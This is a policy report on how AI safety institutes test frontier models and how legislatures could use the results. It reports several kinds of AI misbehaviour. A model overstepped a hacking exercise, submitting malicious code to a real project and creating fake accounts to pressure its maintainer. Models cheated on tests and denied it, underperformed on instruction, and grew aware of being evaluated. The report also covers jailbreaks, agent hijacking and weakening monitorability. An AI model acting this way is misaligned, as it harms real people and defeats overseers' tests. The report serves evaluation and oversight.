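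Byrne's committee, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made the most thorough case for legislation on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It identified ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, make companies report incidents or halt a release. The committee praised the institute's work but stressed that it "is not a regulator", and that voluntary cooperation does not settle disagreements between the institute and a company about whether a model is safe. It thought that a government accountable to Parliament should decide what risk is acceptable. On that view, the institute would supply evidence and ministers would have to defend how they used it.

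### Influence through ministers, agencies and companies

UK AISI cannot issue binding rules and has gained influence mainly by being useful to people who have powers. Transformer contrasts it with the American centre because it feeds its findings into regulatory regimes. Narayan told a parliamentary committee that the institute often talks to Ofcom, the communications regulator, about how to apply Ofcom's rules earlier in a model's development (UK Parliament). The institute is also giving evidence to officials who are considering whether to strengthen the national cyber security framework, possibly through a forthcoming statutory code of practice. If they do, its research could help shape a binding rule.

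Its access to Prime Minister Burnham has been more striking. On 29 November 2026 the institute wrote him a four-page letter on the growing risks of AI. The next day he told the Liaison Committee, which consists mostly of select committee chairs, that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI and had the institute publish its letter that afternoon, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). By contrast, the centre's tests of Fable 5 seem to have had little influence on the decision in Washington that June to restrict it. But Burnham chose to release the British letter, and a prime minister who disliked its contents could have kept it private.

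Developers cooperate with the UK AI Security Institute because it finds faults they can fix and its staff are skilled enough to be worth talking to. The institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. This cooperation proved fragile in September, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Later that month, Kelly (2026) relayed reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would give the institute their next models (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*).

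Access seems to have resumed at least in part. A Foreign Office minister told the Commons on 3 December that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament's *USA*, 2026). This was true of some models, but the minister did not mention the one that Anthropic had withheld. An MP could learn more from a list of models showing when the institute received each one.

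### Would a British law drive developers away?

Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, told the BBC that a national AI law might cut Britain off from the newest models and was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). His argument has some force, because Britain is a much smaller market than the United States or the European Union, and most leading developers are based outside its jurisdiction. A company could release a model late in Britain, or not at all, to avoid an inspection there.

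The argument applies to some of the committee's proposals more than others. A power to block a release might well deter a company, but a duty to report an escape after it happens would give a company little reason to abandon its British customers. The present arrangement does not guarantee early access either, as the September refusals showed.

Byrne's committee ran into the same lack of power when it tried to see a company's evidence. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had examined internal data at Anthropic and found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. When Byrne asked for the full text of the redacted public report, Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British office, refused in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White,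 2026), saying the missing details could help competitors. White accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to verify. Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy within a week in a letter of the same title, sent the same day, 4 December.

Commons committees can order people to produce documents, but in practice they can enforce an order only against someone in Britain. In 2018 a committee obtained internal Facebook papers by ordering an American software executive to hand them over while he was visiting London. The committee also sought evidence from Mark Zuckerberg, but he did not come. UK AISI might help a committee deal with this problem in Anthropic's case. Its researchers could read the full report and tell the committee whether the redactions hide anything that changes the conclusions. They would need the company's consent and probably their minister's.

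### South Korea wrote its institute into law

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month later, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The act lists the institute's tasks, which include analysing risks, developing evaluation methods and cooperating with other countries.

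The institute's legal basis is weaker than it sounds, because under the act the science minister "may" operate it and the government may fund it within the limits of the budget. A minister could therefore let it shrink without breaking the law, and its funding still depends on each year's budget. An American bill to codify the centre at NIST would offer no more security if it used the same wording.

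The act also gives the institute no right to examine a model. Developers of the largest systems must assess and reduce their risks and send the results to the minister, who can demand further information and inspect a company's premises. The institute supports this work, so it may see material that a purely voluntary centre would not. But the duty applies only to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act. The largest fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine of that size would do little to deter a frontier developer from withholding a bad result from the ministry.

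The National Assembly relies on its general powers to oversee this work. Every year its committees inspect ministries and public bodies, and they can call company executives as witnesses. The science committee could ask the institute's host what it had tested and what the minister had received from developers. But these inspections cover the whole government in a few weeks, so a small institute competes for attention with everything else in the science budget.

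### The European Union's AI Office can demand a model

The European Commission created the AI Office within its digital department in January 2024. The office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and has stronger powers than any other body in the table.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the test for "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The office can demand documents to check compliance. If the documents are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a software interface or to the source code. The Commission can order a company to reduce a risk, restrict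 the model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, so it is too early to say whether the office has the staff or the willingness to use them against a large American company.

A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the office. The panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union, and the office may then open an investigation. However, the Commission chooses the experts and can decide not to follow up an alert. The Commission must inform a board of national governments before using its powers in response to an alert, but the act does not require it to inform the European Parliament.

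Parliament follows enforcement through a joint working group set up by its internal market and civil liberties committees. Members can question the Commission in writing, and Parliament can criticise the office when it reviews the Commission's spending. Parliament has more control over the rules themselves. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new act, but the change takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the member governments object within three months. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, Congress would have to pass a law to reverse an official's decision to raise the thresholds.

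Members' informal pressure has had mixed results. In March 2025 several members who had negotiated the AI Act complained to the Commission about drafts of a code of practice, which explains how developers can comply with the Act. They objected that companies could treat some risks to fundamental rights and democracy as optional. The final code requires developers to assess four named risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation). The members won a requirement that developers consider whether there are other risks, but a company can still conclude that there are none.

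Parliament will not routinely see the test results either, because the act requires the office to protect trade secrets. It will get an evaluation of whether the office has enough powers and resources, but that isn't due until August 2028. The European case suggests that a legislature can give the executive strong access rights and still know little about what the executive learns.

It is also the closest we have to a test of Reynolds's fear. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but most of the leading American developers signed at least part of it and kept selling in Europe, which suggests that not every legal duty drives developers away. Still, the EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 70 million, so a company might accept inspection to sell in the EU but not to sell in Britain.

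### Japan, Singapore and Canada

Japan opened its institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The country's 2025 act on promoting AI set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister but did not change the institute. The act calls for companies to cooperate with the government but has no penalties. The institute's testing guides can become part of the law only if ministers adopt them.

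In May 2024, Singapore chose an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its institute. University researchers may find it easier to publish than civil servants do, but they have a less direct link to Parliament, whose members must direct questions to the minister responsible for digital policy.

Canada's institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It belongs to the industry ministry and pays outside researchers for much of its work. The government's bill to regulate AI, which would have given the institute a regulator to advise, lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Canadian ministries publish yearly plans and results for Parliament, so members can follow the institute's spending more easily than its findings.

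### The international network and its joint tests

The institutes in the table and their American counterpart belong to a network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Australia, France and Kenya were also founding members. The network, which Britain coordinates, began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Members mostly compare methods and run tests together, and none can make binding decisions for another.

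In the first joint exercise, several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in how they ran the same test could change the score. In a later exercise led by Singapore, institutes tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. This matters to Korean or Kenyan legislators, who might otherwise assume that an American safety report also describes how the model behaves for their own voters.

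Any legislator can read the institutes' published reports on these exercises, but no member of the network has a duty to present them to its parliament, and the network has no parliamentary body to receive them. Members have mostly run joint exercises on models whose weights anyone can download, so the reports rarely contain results on unreleased models, which a legislature would find hardest to obtain. On 30 November, Burnham offered to open UK AISI's expertise to other countries. A parliament whose government has no institute could gain a great deal if that government accepts the offer and passes on what it learns.

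## What government tests can tell lawmakers about dangerous systems

A legislature that obtains an institute's results still has to work out what they prove. A committee cannot tell from a score of 32% on a test of hacking skill whether anyone is in danger. The score's meaning depends on how the testers translated a feared harm into a number and what they had to leave out.

### From a feared harm to a score

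Testers begin by describing the harm precisely enough to test for it. "AI could help hackers" is too vague, so they specify the attacker, the target and the model's part in the attack. For example, someone with little training might get into a small company's network and direct a model to take over the rest of it. If the attacker is instead a foreign intelligence service, testers need a different test that measures how much time the model saves experts.

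Testers then choose tasks that represent the steps of the harm. "The Last Ones" simulates a whole network attack. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, examines one part of an attack in depth. It gives the model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and awards credit for each stage the model reaches in turning a flaw into a working attack. In biology, nobody can safely rehearse the whole chain, so testers use written questions or harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. These substitutes leave gaps. For example, CAISI's private set of sensitive biological questions measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct.

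The third step is elicitation, which means trying to get the model's best performance, because a determined criminal would keep trying too. In the Kimi K3 test, each attempt on the simulated network could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. Small choices can change the score. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics without the wording its developer recommends, the scores were 5–10% lower.

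Testers repeat each task because a model can succeed once and fail the next time. Repetition also mimics attackers, who may try more than once. After experiments on hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read, NIST advised evaluators to measure success over several attempts. An attack that works one time in ten has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

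A score also needs a comparison. The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial, in which one group attempts a task with the model's help and a similar group has only the internet. Such trials are slow and expensive, so most published government tests compare models with one another. CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates the model's chance of success as

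p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The method can place models on one scale even if they were given different tests, but someone who sees only a single score can miss that a model is excellent at chemistry and poor at hacking.

The testers then state how uncertain the result is. NIST explains that Kimi K3's overall cyber score has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

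Finally, someone has to judge whether the result crosses a threshold. The published American evaluations rank models and describe their abilities, but do not set a score at which a model would be too dangerous to release. Similarly, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* explains that the institute's first report on trends was not meant to recommend policy. This judgement is the hardest step, and the politicians who have to make it therefore get little help.

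### The American evaluations of Chinese models

The US centre published its first evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI (2026) evaluated a successor, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 followed in July, after the June pause in publication.

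| Models | Result | Decision it could inform |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | With a common jailbreak, the most secure of the three answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely to obey a hijacker | Whether federal agencies may use the models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall abilities about eight months behind the best American models | Whether export controls on chips are preserving a lead |
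| GLM-5.2 | Answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, and refused none of ten tasks in developing software attacks | Whether open-weight models need rules of their own |
| Kimi K3 | Reached the most serious stage of attack on none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, compared with an average of 20 for the strongest models | How urgently defenders should prepare for the release of its weights |

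The V4 Pro evaluation is the most useful of these on method. DeepSeek reported that the model matched American models released about two months earlier, while CAISI found that it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Much of the difference came from the choice of tests. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, and two of them used private questions, which DeepSeek was less likely to have trained its model on. On a public test of software repair, V4 Pro scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's private test, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, they scored 44% and 78%. A committee that saw only DeepSeek's numbers could easily conclude that export controls had failed.

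On CAISI's common scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. Based on these scores, if V4 Pro has an even chance of completing a task, GPT-5.5 would complete it about 93% of the time. On a very easy task, both would nearly always succeed.

The lag also depends on the subject. In cyber, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched the abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A committee planning cyber defences should use the shorter figure, since it measures how long defenders have before anyone can download a similar model.

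These results also go out of date quickly. In September 2025, an American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best model and performed about as well. By May 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. In July, none of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2, although that model comes from a different Chinese company. A purchasing ban based on the 2025 figures would need new tests to support it now.

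Officials can also claim more than a test supports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the 2025 results by calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", but the tests covered only three models from one company. Results also depend on the test conditions. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but tested the American models' safeguards as the public encounters them, including any filters their developers had added. That comparison is fair for an agency running a downloaded model itself, but CAISI acknowledged that an agency buying Z.ai's online service might see different results.

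### British results on biology and loss of control

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) drew on two years of research into more than 30 systems. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) summarises its finding that models far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology. This finding could help lawmakers decide on physical controls, such as whether companies that make DNA to order must screen their customers. It does not establish that a novice could produce a weapon, because expert-level answers don't give anyone laboratory skills or materials. A controlled trial with novices would be better evidence of what they could do with a model's help.

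The institute also measured how long its staff needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The time rose roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours, but the staff still got past every system's safeguards. A few hours' work will discourage a casual misuser but probably not an organised group. This result can help lawmakers decide whether a law should accept refusals as a developer's main protection against biological misuse.

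The December 2025 report was fairly reassuring about loss of control. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that models could deliberately underperform when testers told them to, but that the institute had no evidence that they did so spontaneously or tried to copy themselves. The evidence from 2026 is more worrying. The incident that Narayan reported to Parliament happened in July, when UK AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and with the company's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reported that in the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts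 to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

Nine out of 43 is 21%, and if the runs were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. The setting was unusual, so the figure does not estimate how often Mythos 5 would misbehave for ordinary customers. But it is good evidence for rules on containing models during tests and reporting escapes, because those rules apply to settings like this one.

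The incident also raised the question of why the model acted as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the exercise in simulations. The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and they recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. The July incident supports this recommendation because the people involved were real.

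A second British finding matters for any law that relies on companies to supervise their own AI agents. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let overseers catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. A legislature could respond by requiring developers to monitor their agents and to measure how well that monitoring works.

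### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose testers give a model 300 independent opportunities to do something dangerous, such as sabotaging a user's software, and it never does. The true rate could still be about 1%.

To see why, call the chance of a dangerous act in one trial p. The chance of a clean trial is 1 − p, so the chance of 300 clean trials in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The usual upper bound, at 95% confidence, is the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

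(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

For any large number of trials n, the upper bound is roughly 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^−np when p is small, and e^−3 is about 0.05. Here that gives 3/300, again 1%.

The 1% figure is an upper bound, not an estimate. The true rate may be zero or one in 10,000, and testers cannot distinguish these from 1% with 300 clean trials. The difference matters when many people use the model. Over a million uses, a rate of 1% means about 10,000 dangerous acts, while one in 10,000 means about 100. To bring the upper bound down to one dangerous act per million uses, testers would need about three million clean trials.

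Even the 1% bound depends on the trials being independent, the testers noticing every dangerous act, and real use resembling the test. If the 300 trials are ten situations with 30 slight variations each, and the model always behaves the same way within a situation, the testers have only ten independent results and the upper bound rises to about 26%. If the trials are independent but the testers' monitor catches only half of the dangerous acts, the bound doubles from 1% to 2%.

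Differences between trials and real use are harder to correct for, because testers have no formula for how much to add. Customers give models longer tasks, different tools and odd combinations of instructions, and some customers want the model to do harm. If a model starts to misbehave only after eight hours of work and each trial lasts one hour, testers would learn no more about that danger from 3,000 clean trials than from 300. The bound applies only to the model version tested and to uses like those in the trials.

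One confirmed dangerous act is much stronger evidence than a clean record, because it proves that a model can do it, while a clean record only puts an upper limit on how often the act is likely to happen under similar conditions. The same caution applies to tests of ability. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious stage on any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, but if those flaws are typical, it could still do so on up to about 7% of others like them.

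### Scores that are too low, too high or too late

Tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities make it look safer than it is. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals intact, but anyone who downloads the model can remove them, so CAISI described its results on misuse as a lower bound. Better software around a model can also raise its abilities after release. A committee should be wary of a low score from a team that had only a few days and one test set-up.

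Cheating, by contrast, inflates scores. When NIST staff checked the records of a set of 40 cyber tasks, they found three cases of GPT-5 solving a task by finding the answer online and one case of another OpenAI model doing so. UK AISI looked for the same behaviour in five frontier models during hacking exercises and found it in all five (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most of the models did not admit to it when questioned. UK AISI treats its counts as minimums because its automatic monitor may miss some cases. A model that looks up the answer may be a worse hacker than its score suggests, but its willingness to break the rules of the exercise matters for loss of control.

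Other tests have become too easy. In the V4 Pro evaluation, all four models scored between 90% and 100% on three mathematics tests, so these tests barely distinguish them. Four closed models had completed "The Last Ones" by the time of the Kimi K3 report, and the best two did so in six and seven of their ten attempts. With so few attempts, a difference of one success is almost no evidence that one model is better. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a platform, introduced in July 2026, that grades models on data their developers do not have. Keeping the questions private prevents models from memorising the answers, but the questions can still become too easy as models improve.

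Some results come too late. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A test in the month before release cannot prevent an accident that happened while the company's engineers were using the model. Testing can also stop. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that, after the July incident, the institute could resume most of its testing only around the start of October.

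### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or suspicion, that it is being tested. It matters most for tests of what a model tends to do, since a model that behaves well only when tested could pass them all. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

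That figure does not show that the model behaved differently because it suspected a test. It does make any such effect hard to measure, because 300 runs would include only about 12 in which the model was unsuspecting, leaving testers few for comparison. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

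Other evidence suggests that awareness does affect behaviour. Anthropic's investigators looked inside Mythos 5.2 while it worked and linked signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of audit records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the pseudonymous critic cheema (2026), criticises the company for giving little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a separate experiment in which Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on one task, but in only 7% when told in its instructions that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and the author calls it very tentative.

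In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found an effect in the other direction. They compared six models' decisions in safety tests with their decisions in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. A model that misunderstands a test may therefore look more dangerous than it is.

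Lawmakers cannot just add a safety margin to every score, because they do not know whether a given score is too high or too low. The best remedy is probably to compare tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Developers hold most of the records of real use, so a public institute would need their help to repeat that work. Congress could require large developers to share samples of these records with government testers, after removing users' personal details.

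### The 2023 letter and the guidance since

In December 2023, weeks after the US institute's launch, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, with doubts about whether AI safety research was scientific enough to fund. The signatories included the chairman, Frank Lucas, the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and Jay Obernolte, who now wants to make the centre permanent. NIST was preparing to fund outside research in the field, and the members asked how it would choose the recipients. They warned that findings often relied on one another instead of facing criticism from outside experts, and that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions. They wanted NIST to hold this work to the same scientific standards as other federal research.

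The criticism was reasonable in 2023, when no government institute had published a test of a frontier model. Testing practice has since improved on several of the points. CAISI chose its tests for V4 Pro in advance and reproduced one of the developer's scores to check that it was running the model correctly. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together. CAISI's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* lists good practices shared by government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, along with the questions they have not settled.

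NIST's guidance has become more specific too. Its early drafts covered how developers should manage the risk of misuse. Later documents cover the statistics of test scores and the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release. NIST also advises evaluators to check test records for cheating, close loopholes in the tasks and state the rules clearly in the instructions. The November 2026 draft covers uplift, which is how much more people can do with an AI system than without it. This is the most important comparison for biological and cyber misuse.

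The dispute over definitions has also narrowed. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent, without instructions from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The document lists ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government and sharing information publicly. A law that requires incident reporting could use this definition.

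The 2023 letter's complaint about outside criticism is still partly valid. Outsiders can repeat a test on an open-weight model if the questions are public, but not a test that uses CAISI's private questions or an unreleased American model. Private questions are necessary, so the best substitute for outside replication would be to let a few independent scientists inspect them under a duty of confidentiality.

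### Questions to ask about any result

A committee that receives a test result, whether reassuring or alarming, could put these questions to the people who produced it.

- What harm does the test stand for, and which steps of that harm does it leave out?
- Which version of the model did you test, and which safeguards were on?
- How long did you spend trying to improve the score, and was it still rising when you stopped?
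- How many independent attempts did you make, and what range of true rates fits the result?
- How do people without the model, or with an older one, perform on the same tasks?
- Did you choose the tests before you saw any results, and has another team repeated them?
- Did you check the records for cheating and for signs that the model suspected a test?
- When did the company start using the model internally, and what has it changed since your test?
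- What result would have led you to the opposite conclusion?

Good testers will already have most of the answers. If they cannot answer the last question, they have probably described the model without testing a claim about it.

### Evidence for a legal threshold

The computing thresholds in existing laws and bills are easy to state and fairly easy to check. They identify which developers to watch but do not measure danger. A threshold based on test scores would be more directly related to the harm, so it would need better evidence.

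First, lawmakers would need to know that the score predicts the harm. Evidence could come from trials in which novices can complete dangerous steps only with the model's help, or from real attacks that used models with the same score. "The Last Ones" has no defenders, so a threshold based on it alone would include some models whose attacks a well-defended company could stop.

The test would also have to classify models reliably. Suppose a law applied to any model that completed the simulated attack in at least five of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40% would reach the threshold by chance about 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would miss it about 17% of the time. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 50, both error rates fall below 3%, but the test uses ten times as much computing. A company facing a ban will dispute a result from ten attempts, with good reason.

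The evidence needed depends on what the threshold triggers. A rough test is adequate for triggering a duty to report a score or undergo closer testing, because a wrong result would place little burden on the developer. Blocking a release needs stronger proof, ideally from two teams using different tests. Weaker evidence may justify acting on open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights after release. The Institute for Progress lists the point at which such models pose an unacceptable biological risk among the questions the government needs to answer, and no published American evaluation has established that point.

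Any threshold should apply to evidence that outsiders can examine. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The same principle applies to government tests of AI. A statute could require the institute to publish its method and margin of error, keep the dangerous details confidential, and replace a test once the best models regularly complete it.

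On present evidence, cyberattack is the best candidate for a threshold that triggers reporting or further tests, since institutes can simulate whole attacks and count the successes. A biological threshold should wait for more trials with people, though developers could report their existing results in the meantime. For loss of control, the July incident already justifies duties to contain models and report escapes, which do not depend on a test score. Developers could not comply with a law requiring them to prove by testing that a model would never escape, because no number of clean trials can prove that.

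## Whether lawmakers use expert advice when they have it

A committee can get good answers from an institute and still vote as it would have without them. A permanent testing centre, a new congressional office and a mandatory testing regime would each give lawmakers better information, and their supporters assume that better information changes what legislatures do. Researchers have tested that assumption on other subjects, with mixed results. Two AI cases now have a long enough record to compare the advice lawmakers received with the resulting text.

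### What congressional staff say they lack

Supporters of new advisory bodies usually cite a 2016 survey in which only 24% of senior congressional staff were "very satisfied" with their access to nonpartisan expertise. According to *State of the Congress* (Goldschmidt, 2017), the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that trains congressional offices, invited more than 1,900 people to take the survey and received 184 replies. Only about 130 respondents answered the question about expertise. Staff who worry about how Congress works were probably more likely to take part.

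The 24% figure also makes staff sound unhappier than they were. Brookings' *Congress has a capacity problem* reports that another 44% were somewhat satisfied and only 19% were dissatisfied. Time was a bigger complaint, with just 6% very satisfied that members had enough time and resources to understand and consider legislation. Sending members more reports would not help with that, but an adviser who reads a bill for them and points out the weak clause might.

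The share of congressional staff who were very satisfied with their access to expertise was 12% in an early 2022 survey and 32% in a late 2023 survey, according to The Fulcrum's *Staffers say Congress needs improvement and more bipartisanship*. The apparent improvement is hard to judge because the two surveys chose their respondents very differently. For *State of the Congress 2022* (2022), the Congressional Management Foundation picked 128 respected staff members itself. For *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024), the foundation emailed about 2,700 people and heard from 138.

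The 2023 percentages also leave out people with neutral answers or no opinion. Leaving those people out of the 2016 results too raises that year's share who were very satisfied from 24% to 28%. The difference between 28% and the 32% in 2023 is well within the margin of error for samples this small. The surveys therefore give no clear sign that satisfaction changed over those seven years, during which GAO set up its technology assessment team. None of these questions was about AI, and staff who want expertise may still ignore it.

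### An experiment on 76 state legislators

The best evidence that information can change legislators' behaviour comes from an experiment in an unnamed American state. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, describes working there as an intern for a bipartisan group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs. He chose 16 bills on veterans and briefed 76 legislators one at a time, each on four bills picked at random. The briefings covered the problem, the current law, the proposed change and its cost. Because he assigned the bills at random, any consistent difference in support between legislators who were briefed on a bill and those who were not should be due to the briefings.

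Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on, compared with 8.1% of the others. The increase is more than 60%, but from a low base: the 304 briefings produced about 16 extra cosponsorships, or one for every 19 briefings. The true increase is plausibly between 1 and 10 percentage points.

The briefings pointed out a serious drafting error in one bill. Legislators who had heard about the error were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill, even though the sponsor later corrected it. This estimate is based on about 19 briefed legislators, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Of the results, this one is closest to what an adviser on AI would do, since a committee needs to hear about a bad definition or an unworkable test before it votes.

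Legislators who shared an office with someone who had been briefed responded almost 80% as strongly as if they had heard the briefing themselves, though only on bills that reached the floor. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, concludes that changing one person's mind can lead others to follow. An AI office for Congress might therefore not need to brief all 535 members.

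AI would be a harder subject than help for veterans, which hardly anyone opposes. None of the 579 lobbyists registered in that state represented veterans, while on AI, members hear from companies that spend millions of dollars a year on lobbying. The briefings also worked best on legislators who already leaned towards a bill, so they slightly widened the gap between supporters and sceptics. In another experiment, however, first-term members of both parties discussed randomly chosen bills together, and support rose most among members of the party that had not sponsored the bill. If that result holds for AI, joint briefings would do more for a bipartisan bill than separate ones.

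### A trial in Congress

*Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* reports a similar test that Crowley, Scott and colleagues ran in Congress in 2019. They randomly divided 96 offices into two groups. Trained staff asked each office in the first group what it needed to know about child and family policy, then matched it with researchers who could help. The second group received only publicly available research materials.

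Over the next six months, offices in the first group were about 23 percentage points more likely to introduce a child or family bill that mentioned research. They also valued research slightly more as a way to understand an issue, but they did not value it more as a direct basis for policy decisions.

The bill count is limited evidence that lawmakers used research, because a bill could qualify by either citing a study or calling for one. Many AI bills already ask an agency to study something, and a sponsor can add such a request without changing any rule companies would have to follow. Crowley and colleagues did not measure whether the bills were better or whether they passed. Their trial does show that congressional offices will work with outside researchers who first ask what the office needs.

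### Why a respected office could still be easy to ignore

The history of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) provides evidence over a longer period than any experiment. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, Bimber traced OTA's dealings with Congress, compared it with the other support agencies, and argued that its neutrality was a strategy for survival. An adviser to one president gains by being loyal, but an office that serves committees led by rivals loses clients if it takes sides.

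A 1991 project by two think tanks found that members of both parties considered the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) highly credible, largely because it avoided firm stands on policy, according to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019). Congress closed the office four years later. Cato Unbound quotes Bimber's explanation that OTA's part in the policy process was "not as well formalized or institutionalized" as that of its sister agencies.

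A 1974 law requires the Congressional Budget Office to estimate the cost of nearly every bill a committee approves, and sponsors often rewrite a bill to get a better estimate. By contrast, nobody had to consult OTA before a vote. Congress could give technical advice on AI a role similar to that of cost estimates by requiring a short technical note with any bill that sets a threshold or a test for AI models. The note might state, for instance, that no existing test is precise enough for the risk standard in the July text of the FRONTIER Act. Members could still vote for the clause, but they would have the objection in front of them.

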